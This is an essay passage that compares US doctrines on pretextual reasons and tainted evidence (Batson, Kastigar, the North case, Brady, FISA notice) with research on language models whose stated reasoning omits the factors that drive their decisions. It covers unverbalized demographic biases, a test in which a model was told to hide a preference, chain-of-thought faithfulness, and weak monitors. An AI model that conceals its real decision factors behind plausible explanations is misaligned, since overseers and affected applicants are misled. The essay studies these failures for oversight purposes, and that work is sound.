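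According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Flowers v. Mississippi*, the prosecution put 145 questions to the five black jurors it struck, an average of 29 each, and 12 questions in total to the 11 white jurors who served. Prosecutors may have good reasons to investigate a juror's connections in a small town, but they can also use questions to find an excuse for a strike, and avoid uncomfortable comparisons by not asking white jurors the same things. Evans said he had struck Wright partly because she knew several defence witnesses. Three white prospective jurors also had connections to people in the case, but the prosecution did not ask them the same detailed follow-up questions.

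Thomas dissented again, writing that any competent prosecutor would have made the same strikes. Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority but called the case "likely one of a kind". Few defendants have had four earlier trials with the same prosecutor. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row*, Evans struck 41 of the 42 black jurors he could have struck over the six trials.

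Evans's office also prosecuted Terry Pitchford for a killing during a 2004 robbery. The prosecutor struck four of the five black prospective jurors. He said one had come back late to court, two had brothers convicted of violent offences, and the fourth was young, unmarried and a father, like Pitchford. The trial judge declared each reason race-neutral and moved on, and later cut off the defence lawyers twice when they tried to return to the subject. Mississippi's highest court held that Pitchford had given up the argument that the reasons were pretexts.

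In *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), five Supreme Court justices held that this ruling was unreasonable because the trial judge had skipped the third step. The decision left the *Batson* test unchanged but confirmed that judges may not stop after hearing a neutral reason and must give the defence a chance to rebut it. The Court added in a footnote that comparison with similar white jurors is often the only way to prove a violation at that stage. It did not decide whether the strikes were discriminatory, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the four dissenters, called the judgment narrow. The decision may still matter to defendants whose trial judges hurried through the objection as Pitchford's did.

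### What a false reason proves

A judge or jury may find that a stated reason was false without knowing the real one. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), an age-discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer from an employer's false explanation that the employer is "dissembling to cover up a discriminatory purpose."

The jury does not have to draw that inference. As the UNC School of Government explains, the Court had held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) that the employer might still have had a legitimate reason it did not state. A manager might, for example, blame an employee's poor work to avoid admitting that the company is short of money.

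The inference in *Reeves* depends partly on the idea that an employer knows why it dismissed someone and is best placed to explain why. This is much less certain for a language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it did an addition included carrying the 1, which was false, but nothing suggested a cover-up. A false explanation from a model shows that something else produced the answer, but doesn't identify it. To find the actual basis, researchers have to vary the possible factors and see which ones change the decision.

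### A comparison built for models

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that automatically compares similar cases to find unverbalized biases. These are factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but that the model does not cite in its reasoning. The paper uses "bias" descriptively, so a factor the program finds may be legitimate. Unlike hint tests, which plant an artificial clue, the program varies details that a real application might contain, such as the applicant's name or writing style.

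The program compares two versions of each application that differ in one factor. The factor is an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

- **Influence:** among the pairs in which the decision changes, significantly more change in one direction than in the other.
- **Silence:** the model cites the factor as a justification in no more than 30% of those pairs.

To find candidate factors, the program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and lists factors that might sway a biased evaluator. It does not see the tested model's decisions. Another model then writes the paired versions, adding or strengthening the factor in one and removing or reversing it in the other. A third model checks whether the edits changed anything else, and this check eliminated 42% of the candidates.

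The tested model first decides on the original applications. The program drops any factor that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, since such a factor is not hidden. The program then collects decisions on the paired versions, starting with up to 20 applications from each group and doubling the number at each stage. Along the way, it drops factors that the model cites too often when its decision changes and factors that have almost no chance of reaching statistical significance.

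### The test in numbers

Over 2,500 pairs of loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion. The counts that follow are illustrative, chosen to match this published effect. Suppose that the model approved only the minority-religion version in 226 pairs, approved only the majority-religion version in 133, and made the same decision on both versions in the other 2,141. The difference in approval rates is

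(226 − 133) ÷ 2,500 = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired decisions, sets aside the 2,141 pairs in which nothing changed. If religion had no effect, the other 359 should split about evenly, as coin tosses would. The test measures how uneven the split is:

(226 − 133)² ÷ (226 + 133) = 8,649 ÷ 359 ≈ 24.

A value this large would occur by chance about once in a million times. The program tests dozens of factors, so at the usual threshold of 1 in 20, several would probably pass by luck. It therefore uses a stricter threshold, 0.05 divided by the number of factors, which ranges from 0.0003 to 0.0016. The religion result, at about 0.000001, is well below that range.

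In one of the real pairs, the two files differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, so the debt-to-income ratio was the same in both. Claude rejected one application, treating the ratio as an insurmountable concern. It approved the other, where it considered the same ratio outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. It did not cite religion in either case. Across all the pairs in which the decision changed, it cited religion in 12.4%.

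In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude found this suspiciously high for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called it a strong income when the application described him as African American. The prosecutors in *Miller-El* similarly held views on rehabilitation against Fields but not against the other jurors.

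### Results for seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, all now old, on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table lists the unstated factors they found and the largest shift for each, in percentage points.

| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Race 3.3 | English proficiency 3.5, formal tone 3.3, gender 2.1 | Race 5.8 |
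| Gemma 3 27B | Gender 5.0 | English proficiency 4.8, formal tone 4.4 | Race 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gender 2.9 | Gender 2.8, English proficiency 2.1 | Gender 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Race 3.4, gender 3.0 | Gender 1.7 | Race 2.9, gender 2.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Race 3.1 | Gender 2.1 | None |
| QwQ-32B | Race 5.1, Spanish 4.0, gender 3.7 | Gender 2.2, race 2.2 | Gender 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gender 5.1, race 3.7 | Race 6.0, religion 3.7 | Race 4.6 |

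Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or religion favoured minority applicants. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination against these groups, but they did not test this.

The unstated effects are small partly because the models' responses mentioned many of the factors with larger effects. In one test, living near the job raised a candidate's chances by 20 points, and the model's responses always cited it. A factor disclosed in one task can also be hidden in another. English proficiency shifted one model's hiring decisions by 21.5 points, and 79% of that model's responses cited it, but it also affected three models' loan decisions without being mentioned.

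Training a model to reason did not seem to make it disclose more. The reasoning model QwQ-32B and the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are built on the same base. On the loan applications, each had three unverbalized biases and cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected its decisions. In an earlier study, reasoning models were much better than ordinary ones at admitting the influence of planted hints, so results from hint tests may not carry over to the details of ordinary applications.

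Grok's short list is harder to interpret. Grok mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant to the loan. The researchers' formal definition counts such a dismissal as citing the factor, although they also list Grok's dismissals among the cases where their filter is too strict. The definition seems wrong on this point, because a model that calls race irrelevant and is then influenced by it misleads the reader. *Batson* is stricter, since a prosecutor cannot answer an objection simply by denying that race played a part.

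To test the program, the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and hide this preference. The program detected 34 of 40 such biases. It missed the other six because the model that checks for citations wrongly marked them as cited in Gemma's reasoning. When the researchers instructed Gemma to state its preference openly, the program correctly excluded all 40.

### What edited applications can't settle

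Researchers who write both versions of an application avoid the dispute between Thomas and the majority over which jurors are alike, but their edits can still change more than intended. One published pair is supposed to differ only in tone. The applicant wants to "take a nice vacation" and relax in the casual version, while the formal version adds that the vacation will let the applicant's family recharge. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version and approved the formal one, perhaps because of the tone or perhaps because of the mention of family.

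Changing one detail in an application may convey more than one fact about the applicant. Fluency in Spanish, for example, is a skill, but it may also suggest ethnicity. The researchers gave four models applications that mentioned Spanish, French, German or Mandarin. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference, which suggests that the models were not simply responding to a second language. These results come from a first screening with 200 pairs per language, and none of the effects passed the full test.

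An average effect is also weak evidence about any one applicant. Models vary their answers from run to run, so some of the 359 changed decisions in the illustration would have changed anyway. Of these, 226 favoured minority applicants and 133 went against them. Suppose that chance changes were equally common in both directions and that belonging to a minority religion never hurt an applicant. All 133 unfavourable changes would then be due to chance, as would about 133 of the favourable ones, leaving 93 due to religion. The probability that religion decided any one favourable change would be 93 ÷ 226, or about 41%. A pair like the one with the two debt ratios is therefore weak evidence by itself, even if the contrast looks damning. Running each version many times would help, but the researchers ran each only once.

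The program can find only factors that a language model or a person suggests, and both may overlook the same ones. For example, Gemma 3 27B's mistake about random numbers came from the names "max" and "min", which few people would have suggested. The results also vary between runs. In five runs on the loan applications with Gemma 3 12B, the program found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. A judge who applies *Batson* doesn't have to search for the forbidden factor, because the law already specifies it.

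### Rules that do not require intent

Under *Batson*, the judge must decide whether the prosecutor discriminated on purpose. Justice Stephen Breyer, concurring in *Miller-El*, thought this task was sometimes hopeless, because the basis for a strike "may be invisible even to the prosecutor". Miller-El's claim had taken 17 years and come before 23 judges, of whom six found a violation and 16 did not. Semel (2022), an expert report on jury selection in Kansas, lists the failure to deal with implicit bias among *Batson*'s shortcomings. A judge who sees the prosecutor every week may also be reluctant to find pretext, because that comes close to calling the prosecutor a liar.

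Washington's supreme court responded in 2018 with General Rule 37. A judge in that state must refuse a strike if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor in it, even without finding intentional discrimination. The rule defines the observer as someone who knows that unconscious and institutional biases have kept people off juries. California adopted a similar statute, which has applied to criminal trials since 2022. Under it, a judge must refuse a strike if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would view race, or another protected characteristic, as a factor.

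Judges in both states still compare jurors. Under California's statute, the jurors' answers need only be similar, so courts do not have to look for the close match that Thomas wanted. The statute also forbids judges to imagine reasons the lawyer did not give, which rules out the possibility that *Hicks* left open for employers. Washington's rule presumes that some common reasons are invalid because they are associated with past discrimination. These include having a close relationship with someone convicted of a crime and having a child outside marriage. The prosecutor in *Pitchford* gave reasons of both kinds.

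Dropping the intent requirement makes even more sense for language models. Researchers can measure whether a factor changed a model's decisions, but they have no agreed way to establish that the model meant to discriminate or to hide the factor. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that an unstated factor undermines oversight whether or not the model concealed it deliberately. A list of suspect reasons could also be useful, because their program does not detect when a model's stated reason is a stand-in for race or gender.

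The objective observer standard is less useful when someone can rerun the model. Washington's judges have to ask how a strike could look because they cannot repeat jury selection with the juror's race changed. Researchers can make the equivalent change and rerun a model, so they do not need to rely on appearances, which could lead them to condemn a chance result or trust a biased decision that came with sensible reasons. A loan applicant who has only one decision and its explanation is closer to the judge's position. A low standard of suspicion would be reasonable in that case if it led only to a second look by a person. The consequence in Washington is also mild, since the juror whom the lawyer wanted to remove stays in the pool.

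## Burden of proof and records made in advance

Under *Batson*, a defendant has to produce some evidence of discrimination before the prosecutor must explain anything. American law reverses the burden when the government forces a witness to talk and later prosecutes that witness. The prosecution must then prove where its evidence came from, and its best proof is usually a record it made before the witness spoke.

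### The duty in *Kastigar*

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves in a criminal case. The government can override a witness's refusal to testify by granting use immunity. The witness must then answer, but prosecutors may not use the answers, or anything derived from them, against the witness in a criminal case. They may still prosecute the witness with other evidence.

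The witnesses who challenged this arrangement in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) argued that nobody could police it, because a prosecutor might take a name or a lead from the testimony and cross-examination might never reveal it. The Court upheld the statute but put the burden of proof on the government. Once a defendant shows that they testified under immunity, the prosecution must prove that all its evidence comes from a legitimate source "wholly independent of the compelled testimony". Merely denying misuse is not enough, because the Court did not want a witness's rights to depend on the good faith of prosecutors.

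In *Lara*, the Californian drug case, the judge let the prosecution withhold its subpoenas because the defendant had not shown that agents had hidden a source. A *Kastigar* defendant does not have to detect misuse of his testimony, since the immunity order triggers the prosecution's duty and both sides know about the order. A defendant receives no equivalent document when agents use a secret tip.

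Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Kastigar v. United States*, expected the duty to achieve little. He thought the government would meet it by "mere assertion" whenever the witness had no contrary evidence. Even an honest prosecutor, he added, could not rule out that one of the hundreds of people in an investigation had used the testimony.

### What *North* demanded

Eighteen years later, a federal appeals court made the duty very hard to meet. Oliver North had worked on the National Security Council staff while the US government secretly sold weapons to Iran and officials diverted the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Congress gave him immunity, and in July 1987 he testified for six days on live national television. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel leading the criminal investigation, then prosecuted North, and a jury convicted him on three of twelve counts.

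The trial judge had found that Walsh's team knew about every important witness before North spoke. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), two of the three judges held that this was not enough, because immunised testimony can shape what a witness says even if prosecutors found that witness independently. A senior Justice Department official had watched North on his office television while leading a team that prepared the attorney general to testify. A CIA lawyer had taped the broadcasts and annotated the transcripts. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, testified to Congress before North did, then asked to return afterwards. He revised his account, recalled things he had not remembered before, and later became a key witness at North's trial.

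The trial judge saw no harm in immunized testimony refreshing a witness's memory if the witness then told the truth. The appeals court replied that *Kastigar* forbids using the immunized testimony, whether or not the resulting evidence is true. Similarly, a language model's answer can be correct even if its explanation misstates how the model reached it.

The court also found it insufficient that prosecutors had warned witnesses to speak only from personal knowledge. North argued that nobody could filter every answer that way. The judge's private reading of the grand jury transcripts was not enough either, because it would have revealed North's words only where a witness attributed them to him. Similarly, someone who reads a model's trace for signs of a hint can find it only where the model attributes something to the hint.

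The appeals court sent the case back for a hearing on each witness and, if necessary, each line of testimony. The prosecution would have to show that, more likely than not, neither the witness nor the prosecutors questioning them had made any use of North's testimony. Chief Judge Patricia Wald, dissenting, pointed out that North's lawyers had not identified any tainted statement. The majority thought this objection put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

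Wald also criticised the majority for writing in the passive voice that witnesses "were thoroughly soaked" in the testimony, because officials from North's own administration had soaked themselves in it. The majority conceded the point of style but said the witnesses' motive would not affect North's rights. A witness who wants to help the defendant can abuse this rule by watching the testimony and then claiming to be unable to separate it from their own memories.

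### Sealed statements and screened prosecutors

Walsh had foreseen the problem. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law* recounts that, before Congress heard the immunised testimony, his staff hurried to record what potential witnesses knew, a practice lawyers call canning. They filed sealed evidence with the court. They also tried to avoid news of the testimony and kept a file of the times someone came across it.

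A statement written in June cannot contain anything that its author first learned in July. A witness who says in January that a July broadcast did not affect them may be lying or may honestly not know. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could not report that a stocking's position had influenced them, and people are unlikely to be better at tracing the source of a memory. A judge can also compare the June statement with the January testimony item by item. In *Murray*, the judge would have learned more from a draft warrant application written before the agents forced the warehouse door than from their later testimony about what they had intended.

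Such records protect only what the witness said at the time, and only if somebody reads them. North's lawyer told the appeals court that the trial judge had never seen the canned interviews, and the appeals judges could not tell from the record how much weight to give the sealed material. A written document is also of little use if its author had already heard the protected statements. In a case about security guards and a shooting in Iraq, later appealed to the D.C. Circuit (2011), the trial judge found that exposure to the defendants' statements had tainted a guard's written journal and the testimony of several witnesses.

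Screening keeps protected material away from the people who build the case. Federal prosecutors use it when they seize files that may include a suspect's correspondence with a lawyer. A separate filter team reads the files first and passes on only what the prosecutors may see. Screening fails if nobody recognises that the material is protected. In an earlier case that the D.C. Circuit discussed, a federal prosecutor read three volumes of a man's testimony without realising that state law had given the man immunity. The court in that case doubted that the prosecutor could have put the testimony out of his mind.

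Screening also fails when the information reaches the case through someone outside the screened team. Walsh argued on rehearing that if his prosecutors were free of taint, their evidence must be too. The D.C. Circuit called this the "Look ma, no hands" reading of *Kastigar*. A friendly witness's private lawyer could listen to the testimony and coach the witness, and the prosecution would benefit without hearing it. The court added that canning was one way to meet the burden, but not required. If the prosecution showed that a witness had recorded their account before exposure to the testimony, the defendant would have to produce something to challenge it.

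Walsh decided that the hearing would be too difficult and burdensome, and dropped the case. He did no better against John Poindexter, North's former superior, even though the trial judge had taken more care. The judge compared the proposed testimony with earlier statements and found that most witnesses had nothing new to say. He ordered a hearing for the five witnesses he had doubts about. North, now a witness, said he could not tell his own memories from what he had heard Poindexter say, but the judge thought he was lying and let him testify.

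In *United States v. Poindexter*, the appeals court reversed every conviction, and Judge Ginsburg wrote that Walsh had not met his burden of proof. According to the Office of Independent Counsel, the court required proof that the testimony had not influenced witnesses even in ways "for which they cannot at this time consciously account". Chief Judge Abner Mikva objected that a defendant's friend now needed only "a well timed case of amnesia". His objection is strong, because a finding that North was lying about his memory was at least some evidence that he remembered the events independently of the testimony.

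### Early answers from a model

Researchers can make a similar record for a model with the early-answer test, in which they cut the reasoning short or skip it and ask for the answer. If the model gives the same answer after its full reasoning, they have reason to doubt that the reasoning produced it, whereas a prosecutor hopes to show that a witness's account stayed the same after exposure.

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2023 for *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one of their questions, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to multiply the two figures to find that 7.2% of the population own at least four. If it still picks 7.2% when the researchers cut off its reasoning before the multiplication, it did not need to write that step.

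The researchers collected 100 chains of thought for each problem from a model with 175 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). In the table, a score of 0 would mean that cutting the reasoning short never changed the answer. Higher scores mean that the answer changed more often, or still changed when the cut came later in the text.

| Type of question | Early-answer score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
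|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a text | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| Elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| School science, harder set | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| School science, easier set | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers to the algebra problems but fewer than 10% in each of the three science sets. It could affect answers without improving them. On the logic questions, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, and on text completion it made the model perform worse.

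Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. In a separate test on sums, larger models relied less on their written steps, and each model relied less on them when the sums were easier. These models are obsolete, but the 2026 tests with hints that required a calculation suggest the same pattern. An unchanged answer is still only weak evidence of unfaithfulness, since post-hoc reasoning can be faithful.

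A forced answer also differs from a sealed statement because the researchers had to interrupt the model and ask for its most likely answer. They learned what it would have said at that point, not what it had settled on in the uninterrupted run. Reading the model's activations avoids the interruption. Cox and colleagues read them at the last point before the reasoning began and could already predict many of the final answers.

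The timing of such a reading is crucial. Li and colleagues could also tell from DeepSeek-14B's activations whether its reasoning included steps such as identifying a security flaw, with scores from 0.84 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. But they recorded the activations while the model reread reasoning it had already written, and a simple classifier that saw only the words did about as well. Like the guard's journal, the recording was made too late to show what was there beforehand.

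### Marking each link in a claim

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a model's reasoning helps people oversee it should include a licensing statement with the claim. The statement specifies the property claimed, the text or activations examined, and the chain of links that the conclusion needs. The claimant marks each link as supported by a test, unsupported after a test, or assumed. The conclusion is licensed if every link is supported, and conditionally licensed if at least one is assumed and none is unsupported. If any link is unsupported, the conclusion is not licensed.

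In the paper's worked example, a university wants to check whether a tutoring assistant defers to authority. The example uses the results of the paper's experiment with the Stanford professor.

| Link | Mark | Conclusion that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to its trace | Unsupported | Not licensed: showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer |
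| From the trace to the answer | Assumed | Conditionally licensed: treating the answer as based on the stated reasoning |
| From the trace and answer to the monitor's verdict | Supported | Licensed: using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases |

Of the experiment's initial 398 questions, the model gave the professor's wrong answer to 112, including 48 it had answered correctly without the professor. Because the monitor's perfect score came from only 22 cases, its true accuracy on similar cases could plausibly be as low as 84.6%. To test the first link, the researchers copied activations from runs without the professor into runs with the professor and measured how far this restored the correct answer. Across 30 cases, the amount restored had almost no correlation with whether the trace mentioned the professor (r = 0.006). The sample was too small to show that the mentions were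 unfaithful, so "unsupported" here means unproven.

In the other case study, on security flaws, some evidence supported the first link, but the last one failed. Neutralising the internal pattern associated with identifying a flaw removed that step from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it. It also changed 15 verdicts, but the researchers could compare only 36 pairs, and the statistical evidence was borderline (p = 0.051 for verdicts and 0.034 for the missing step). Across the three models tested, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When the researchers required quoted evidence from the code, the jury accepted almost no analyses as correct.

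This failure depends partly on the jury and the scoring. The original jury did not significantly beat the baseline even when it only had to separate correct analyses from all others. In an exploratory test, a jury of models from three companies did so, getting 71% right against a baseline of 53%. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors. They warn that agreement with human graders will not be enough to test monitors that may be better than people, and suggest checks such as running the supposed attack on the code.

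The standard resembles a burden of proof because claimants must supply the evidence, and a failed test counts against them even if it does not prove the opposite. It also goes item by item, as the hearing in *North* would have done. But it is much more lenient. A *Kastigar* court would not let a prosecutor assume, even conditionally, that a witness had ignored the immunised testimony. Claimants also fill in the statement themselves, without cross-examination, and the standard sets no general threshold for calling a link supported. In the example, a rule that looked only at the answers did as well as the monitor. A sceptical opponent would therefore have asked for harder cases, but the monitor received its mark without them.

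### Keeping the first draft

These checks are impossible if the records are gone. An investigator examining a disputed answer needs the prompt, the raw trace, the answer, the exact model version and the settings. A provider's summary is a poor substitute for the raw trace. Logs also need a trustworthy date. Walsh filed his sealed material with a court, and a developer could similarly give an outside party a digital fingerprint of each log. That party could later detect any change to the log without having read its contents.

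California requires police agencies to keep the first draft of any official report written wholly or partly with AI for as long as they keep the report itself, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524*. Some departments use software that turns body camera audio into a draft report, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) describes. The bill became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). The resulting provision, the California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*, also requires each agency to have a policy on these reports. Each report must name every AI program used, state prominently that AI helped write it, and carry the signature of the officer who prepared it.

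The first draft records what the software produced before the officer edited it. In the New Mexico case where an officer mentioned a "whisper stop from DEA" to a dispatcher, such a draft might have included the remark, and its absence from the final report would then have suggested that the officer deleted it. But if nobody mentions the tip near the microphone, the draft will omit it. The officer already knows about the tip when the recording begins and can decide not to mention it, and the draft cannot reveal that decision.

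An earlier version of California's rule would have required agencies to keep every draft. The version in force on 1 January 2026 covers only the first draft, which it defines as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence" (California Legislature, *California Code, Penal Code*). An agency can therefore discard the intermediate versions, which might show how the officer's account developed. Amendments also reduced the required audit trail and provided that a draft is not the officer's official statement (California Legislature, *SB 524*, 2025). A defence lawyer who finds a discrepancy can show that somebody edited the text, but not that the officer once gave a different account.

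### Who should have to prove it

The developer of a model usually holds the model, its logs and the raw traces, while the person who challenges a decision may have only the answer. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) explains that courts ask challengers to justify their requests for access, but challengers need the access to justify them. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence. A New Jersey defendant succeeded partly because an audit of a similar program had found a flaw that its documentation did not reveal. That audit was possible only because another court had ordered disclosure.

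*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes shifting the burden of proof in some copyright cases. The burden would shift only after a court found that a developer had trained a model unlawfully. The court would then presume that later models built mainly on that model's outputs were also tainted, and their developers would have to prove an independent, lawful origin or show that they had removed the taint. The paper justifies this shift on the grounds that developers have easy and exclusive access to the records.

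The same argument about access applies to a model's stated reasons, but no developer could meet the full *Kastigar* burden, because no one could prove that a particular word in a prompt had no influence on an answer. The model's assurance would count for less than a witness's. The *Kastigar* burden is strict because it protects a constitutional right against a government that chose to compel the testimony, and most users of a model have no comparable claim.

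A two-stage burden would be more practical. The challenger would first show that a particular factor shifts the model's decisions, for instance by using paired applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. The developer would then have to produce the dated records and tests that support its explanation of the disputed decision. Challengers would need enough access to run the model, but they would not need its source code. A developer that presents a trace to users as the reason for a decision should have to support that claim before anyone challenges it, because the developer chose to make the claim and holds the evidence.

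## Duties to disclose sources and reasoning

A defendant who does not know that an official account is incomplete has no reason to contest it, so a burden of proof is of little use until somebody discloses the missing part. American criminal law has no general rule requiring prosecutors to tell a defendant how an investigation began. It has several narrower disclosure duties, which differ in who has to act first.

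| Duty | What it covers | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) | Evidence that favours the defendant | The prosecutor's own judgement that the evidence is favourable and important enough |
| *Roviaro v. United States* (1957) | An informant's identity | A defence request, which the judge weighs against the need for secrecy |
| 50 U.S.C. 1806(c) | Evidence obtained or derived from foreign-intelligence surveillance | The government's plan to use it against someone whose communications it intercepted |
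| 18 U.S.C. 3504 | Unlawful electronic surveillance | The defendant's claim that evidence came from it |

Developers of language models disclose what they know about their models' reasoning mostly by choice.

### What the four duties require

John Brady admitted taking part in a fatal robbery in Maryland but said his companion had done the killing. His lawyer asked to see the companion's statements, but the prosecution withheld the one in which the companion admitted the killing. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process when they withhold favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. Under later decisions, evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome.

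Prosecutors must make that prediction before the trial, usually with nobody checking it. The *Brady* rule also fits hidden sources badly. An unlawful wiretap that correctly identified a truck full of drugs does not show that the driver is innocent. It could help the driver get the drugs excluded, but lower courts disagree about whether *Brady* covers evidence that matters only to a motion to suppress. According to Human Rights Watch, the prosecutor in *Lara*, the Californian drug case, told the judge that he would not hand over the drug agency's subpoenas because nothing in them could conceivably count as *Brady* material.

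The government lost *Roviaro*, the case that officials cite to defend parallel construction. An informant known as John Doe had driven Albert Roviaro to collect a package of heroin while a police officer hid in the trunk of the car. The Court accepted that the government may usually keep informants' identities secret, because people will stop giving information if it exposes them. It ruled against the government here because Doe was the only other participant in the deal and might have contradicted the officers. In *McCray v. Illinois* (1967), however, the Court let police withhold an informant's name at a hearing about whether they had adequate grounds for an arrest. An informant who only supplies a tip therefore usually stays anonymous, although the judge still knows that an informant was involved.

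The U.S. Code's *Use of information* provision, 50 U.S.C. 1806, requires the government to notify a person whose communications it intercepted, and the court, before it uses information "obtained or derived from" foreign-intelligence surveillance against that person. The person can then ask the court to suppress the evidence on the ground that the surveillance was unlawful.

Under 18 U.S.C. 3504, the government must affirm or deny that evidence came from unlawful electronic surveillance, but only after the defendant claims that it did. Courts want some basis for the claim, which is hard to find when the surveillance is secret. The statute refers only to unlawful surveillance, so a prosecutor who considers the surveillance lawful has an argument for not answering.

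A Texas case described by Human Rights Watch shows how hard it is to establish that basis. Syed Ali, who ran a smoke shop, was charged with selling synthetic marijuana. The FBI had originally included him in a terrorism investigation, and his lawyer suspected that foreign-intelligence surveillance had started the case. The prosecution called the lawyer's request a "fishing expedition" and objected that he had no evidence of any intercepts, without saying whether any existed.

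### How the Justice Department reread "derived from"

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant. This includes messages that Americans send to those foreigners. Agents could use such a message to apply to the intelligence court for a traditional surveillance order, which names a particular target, and prosecutors could then use the resulting recordings at trial. Until 2013, prosecutors notified defendants of the traditional order but not of the Section 702 collection that had helped obtain it.

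The Supreme Court did not know this in February 2013, when it decided *Clapper v. Amnesty International* and threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications. Solicitor General Donald Verrilli had assured the justices that defendants would receive notice and could bring their own challenges, and the Court repeated that assurance in its opinion.

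Defence lawyers had meanwhile noticed a speech that Senator Dianne Feinstein gave in December 2012. Arguing for the law's renewal, she implied that it had helped in several prosecutions where the defendants had received no notice. Verrilli learned that the department's practice did not match his assurance and concluded that the practice had no sound legal basis. The department changed its reading of "derived from", and in October 2013 it gave the first such notice to Jamshid Muhtorov, a terrorism defendant in Colorado.

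Some defendants received notice very late. Mohamed Osman Mohamud had already been tried in Oregon and was awaiting sentence when it came. Agron Hasbajrami had pleaded guilty, and the judge let him withdraw the plea because the earlier notice, which mentioned only the traditional order, was "misleading". In one case the government said that it "had not considered the particular question" of whether the later surveillance derived from the earlier collection. The defence replied that it "strains credulity" that the government had overlooked the doctrine of taint.

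In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Section 702 data for Hasbajrami's communications without a warrant. She still admitted the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith, so Hasbajrami gained little from the ruling. But no court could have ruled on the searches in his case if the department had kept its old practice of not giving defendants notice.

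The new reading has a serious gap. In 2017 the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, told Congress that the government decides whether evidence is "derived from" Section 702 by an analysis like the one courts use for the fruit of the poisonous tree, including the exceptions for independent sources and inevitable discovery. In *Murray*, the agents had to persuade a judge that they would have sought the warrant without breaking into the warehouse. Under the approach Coats described, government lawyers can decide for themselves that a source was independent, and then the defendant gets no notice and the judge has nothing to review. Human Rights Watch also found that officials saw no duty to give notice of surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which governs much of the spying abroad. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Moalin* that the Fourth Amendment requires notice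 when prosecutors use evidence derived from foreign-intelligence surveillance, although its decisions bind only federal courts in the western states.

The notice provision remains in force, but the future of Section 702 is uncertain. Tucker (2026) reported in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* that members of both parties had defeated attempts at a short extension. The authority lapsed on 12 June. Collection continues because the intelligence court approved a one-year certification in March, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a calculation that it can continue until 17 March 2027. Congress is arguing over whether to require a warrant before agents search the data for Americans' messages. A judge would then review the search beforehand, but the requirement would not settle when a defendant learns of it.

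### How the duties fail

The Supreme Court has held that prosecutors have a duty to learn of evidence favourable to the defendant that is known to others acting on the government's behalf in the case, including the police. Prosecutors have avoided this duty by arguing that intelligence agencies are not part of the prosecution. In *United States v. Simmons*, a homicide and drug case in New York, prosecutors made this argument about the National Security Agency, wrote that they therefore had no duty to disclose anything it held, and added that they had "no reason to believe" their evidence came from the agency. A prosecutor could honestly say this after receiving a tip from a unit that hides its sources from prosecutors.

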